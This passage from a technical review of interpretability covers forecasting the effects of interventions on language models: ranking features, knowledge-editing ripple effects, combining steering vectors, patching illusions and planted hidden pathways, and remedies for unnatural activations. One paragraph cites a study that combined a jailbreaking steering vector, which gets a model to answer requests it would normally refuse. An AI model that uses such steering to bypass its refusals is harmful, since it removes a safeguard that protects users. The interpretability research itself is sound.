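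The two features differ in which later features they feed. Goel and colleagues ranked these connections by weight, adjusted for how often the connected features are active together. The feature that mattered feeds features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The other feeds features for hexadecimal colour codes, which suggested that it would matter for a different question. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green and inhibited this second feature, the answer changed from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

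They then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the candidates. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and guessing would average 0.5.

| What Opus 4.7 saw about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Texts that most activate it | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it directly promotes | 0.446 |
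| Those texts and its downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual descriptions were barely better than guessing. Downstream connections helped, but a score of 0.355 in a group of four still means the right feature ranked just below second place on average. The groups were deliberately hard, and ten are too few to estimate how large the improvement would be elsewhere.

### When an edit changes one fact and not its consequences

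Knowledge editing changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to one factual question. If an edit makes Anna Tom's mother, the model should also list Tom among Anna's children. *ChainEdit* (2025) credits Cohen and colleagues with creating the first systematic benchmark of these ripple effects, RippleEdits, in 2024. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) describes the benchmark's categories, which cover both facts that should change and facts that shouldn't.

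*SUIT* (2025) compares three editing methods on 100 single edits about well-known subjects. The scores are accuracies:

| What the model has to get right after the edit | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new fact, using another name for the subject | 0.131 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Facts that follow logically from it | 0.188 | 0.210 | 0.257 |
| Two-step questions that start from the edited fact | 0.256 | 0.482 | 0.497 |
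| Two-step questions that end with the edited fact | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Facts that the edit should leave alone | 0.220 | 0.597 | 0.500 |

MEMIT's low scores throughout suggest that many of its edits failed or did general damage. The results for AlphaEdit and SUIT are more informative because models edited with either method applied the new fact perfectly to other names for the subject, but got only a fifth to a quarter of its logical consequences right.

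The fourth row fits what Zhang and colleagues found in their eight-layer transformer, which couldn't use a fact as the second step of a question if it had learned that fact only in isolation, as an edit teaches it. If an edit changes the place where the model looks up Tom's mother when the question names Tom, the model may still retrieve the old answer from somewhere else when asked about "the mother of the company's founder". Nobody has shown that this is why the edits in the table failed.

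More recent figures are scarce. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests LLaDA and Dream, two models that generate text by filling in masked words. The models scored 0.33 and 0.50 on the logical consequences of successfully edited facts, but these scores cover only nine and eight facts.

### Finding a fact and knowing where to change it

In 2023, Hase, Bansal and colleagues found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that the layer where denoising patching best restored a fact was a poor guide to the layer where editing the fact would work best.

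Denoising identifies a place through which the right information passes, but an edit only has to write the new answer before later layers read it. A layer that plays little part in recalling the old fact may therefore work well for an edit. Shah and colleagues avoided this problem because they chose ablations using scores fitted on other ablations.

### Adding two steering vectors

To make a steering vector for a trait such as conciseness, researchers typically subtract a model's average activations on wordy text from its average activations on concise text. Adding the vector to the residual stream makes the output more concise. If traits were independent, adding the vectors for two traits would produce both effects.

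*ORBIT* (2026) reports measurements that show why it is unreliable to predict the effect of adding two vectors from the effect of each alone. At layer 14 of one model, the vectors for a concise and an expert tone had a cosine similarity of −0.45, and the vectors for a casual and an empathetic tone had a cosine similarity of 0.46. If two vectors have equal length, adding both pushes the model towards each trait by 1 plus the cosine, where 1 is the push from that trait's vector alone. The pushes towards concise and expert tones would therefore each be 55% of their separate strength, and those towards casual and empathetic tones would each be 146%. The vectors' lengths also matter, and they varied substantially between traits. If the expert vector were three times as long as the concise one, the push towards conciseness would be 1 − 3 × 0.45 = −0.35, and the model would become wordier.

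One correction is to remove the overlap before adding. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) includes it among four ways of combining vectors:

v₂′ = v₂ − (v₂ · v̂₁) v̂₁

Here v̂₁ is the first vector scaled to length 1. The first trait now gets its full push, but the push towards the second may weaken. If the vectors have equal lengths and a cosine of −0.45, it falls from 0.55 to 0.35, because the first vector still points partly against the second trait. *ORBIT* instead rotates activations within subspaces at right angles to one another.

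Results from 2024 and 2025 disagreed about whether simply adding steering vectors works. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement to poor choices of layer and strength. The study combined vectors for language, conciseness and jailbreaking (getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse). Addition worked reliably once each vector had a suitable layer and strength, and it worked better when the vectors were closer to being at right angles. This helps more with steering a model than with predicting what an intervention will do, because researchers have to find those settings first. Even vectors at right angles can interact in later layers, for example by enlarging the divisor in layer normalisation.

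### A patch that works by the wrong route

An intervention can have exactly the predicted effect for the wrong reason. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues described one such case, the subspace-patching illusion. Subspace patching replaces only the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction.

Suppose an activation has three entries. The first varies with the input, but no later component reads it. The second is always 0 on real inputs, though later layers would respond strongly if it weren't. The third carries the information that the model really uses. The output is 3 × (second entry) + (third entry), and its sign determines the answer. Now patch along the direction halfway between the first two entries:

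| Run | First entry | Second entry | Third entry | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Source of the patch | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Original after the patch | 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

The patch flips the answer by giving the second entry a value that the model never produces. Patching the whole activation would have left that entry at 0. The flip makes the chosen direction appear to carry the relevant information, even though the third entry hasn't changed.

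Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, showed that interventions commonly create such unnatural activations. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius r. If a researcher takes the first coordinate from the point (r, 0) and the second from (0, r), the result is (r, r), which is 41% further from the centre than the disc's edge. Mixing coordinates can produce unnatural points for any shape except a box aligned with the axes. In real networks, Grant and colleagues found similar shifts after three common procedures: adding an average difference between two classes, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and swapping subspaces. They also point out that Lindsey and colleagues multiplied some feature values by as much as 15. Ablation can also create unnatural activations,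 because a network running with all its parts may never produce the activations that result when some are set to zero.

Many of these shifts are harmless because they don't affect later layers. Others activate a route that is inactive on natural inputs. In one example by Grant and colleagues, a small network assigns an input to class A if its score is above 0. Adding the average difference between classes A and B to one class B input raises its score from 0 to 0.5, which changes its assigned class to A as intended. But the whole increase comes from a unit that is inactive on every natural input of either class.

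A patch can also look harmless in one context and change the answer in another. In an extension of the same example, a context signal normally has to reach 1 before the network switches to a third class. After the patch, the network switches at 0.75, so an experiment that only used signals below 0.75 would miss the change.

### How common wrong routes are

In a real network, researchers don't know which successful interventions worked through the wrong mechanism. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B so that they could check. The pathways are inactive on every test prompt, so the models behave as before, but an intervention can activate them. If a successful intervention fails once the pathway is switched off, it worked through the wrong mechanism.

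The worst results came from distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction until swapping activations along it produces the desired answer. Because DAS optimizes only for that answer, it will find a shortcut if there is one. On a task where the model has to choose "he" or "she", 81–100% of DAS's successes depended mainly on the planted pathways when those pathways involved neurons outside their normal range. Even when Liu and Chen kept DAS from using the directions that carried the real information, swaps still produced the desired answer, mostly through the planted pathways.

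These percentages aren't estimates for ordinary models, which may have few such pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% for subject-verb agreement in one setting, but only when the researchers had barred DAS from the main directions. This partly supports Wu and colleagues, who had disputed how often the illusion occurs in practice. However, the check can miss a pathway in which each neuron stays within its own range but the combination is unnatural.

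### Proposed remedies

The simplest remedy is to flag patched activations that are far from natural ones. *reward-lens* (2026) is a software library for studying the models that score answers during training. It measures how far a patched activation is from natural ones using the Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for how much natural activations vary in each direction, and flags any distance above 2. It then labels a flagged patch "pernicious" if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference in score.

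I doubt this rule works. With the usual formula, natural activations in 768 dimensions have a typical distance of about √768, or 28, so a threshold of 2 would flag nearly all of them. The label would then depend only on effect size, and patches that work by the right mechanism also have large effects.

Liu and Chen's tests suggest that a better threshold wouldn't be enough. They used AUC, where 0.5 is chance, to measure how well various scores separate wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones. Distance to the nearest natural activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the "he" or "she" task, so the wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Mahalanobis distance gave inconsistent results across models and tasks.

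Their alternative is to rerun the model after the patch while limiting every later neuron to the range it has on natural prompts with the same answer, then measure how much of the decision disappears. This scored 0.82 to 1.00 when individual neurons left their normal range. When only the combination of neuron values was unnatural, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. In most of those cases, it helped to first move each layer's activations towards similar natural ones.

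Researchers can also try to prevent the problem while training the intervention. Grant and colleagues added a term to DAS that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended properties. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, giving this term a small weight brought the activations closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy. In a toy task, directions trained this way worked better on classes they hadn't been trained on. But Grant and colleagues caution that a hidden pathway may still be active even when the shift is smaller. Liu and Chen instead penalised unnatural activity in later layers. In GPT-2, this cut the share of DAS successes that relied on planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%, though it didn't remove the false successes of the restricted search.

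### When forecasts have been reliable

Predictions have worked best for small changes, because interactions shrink as the clean and corrupted activations become more similar. But in the indirect-object task, the induction heads did not show up when the clean and corrupted prompts were very similar, so a reliable prediction may cover only part of a circuit.

The new intervention should also resemble those used to make or test the forecast. COAR's correlation on ResNet-18 fell from 0.74 to 0.68 when the share of ablated filters rose from the 10% used for fitting to 15%. The decline was mild, but 15% is close to 10%, and the filters were still chosen at random. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) recommends stating the distribution of interventions with every score. Swapping each internal variable with a probability of 10% tests a much weaker claim than swapping each with a probability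 of 50%, and a high score on one doesn't establish the other.

The precision of the estimate also depends on the number of tests. By Asiaee's simplest formula, researchers need about 740 independent tests to estimate the average of a score between 0 and 1 to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, and about 18,400 to estimate it to within 0.01. That guarantee fails if researchers keep checking the result and stop when they like it, so Asiaee also gives intervals that remain valid under repeated checking. Neither kind of interval covers interventions outside the stated distribution. To forecast the effect of removing whole circuits, researchers would have to include such removals in the tests.
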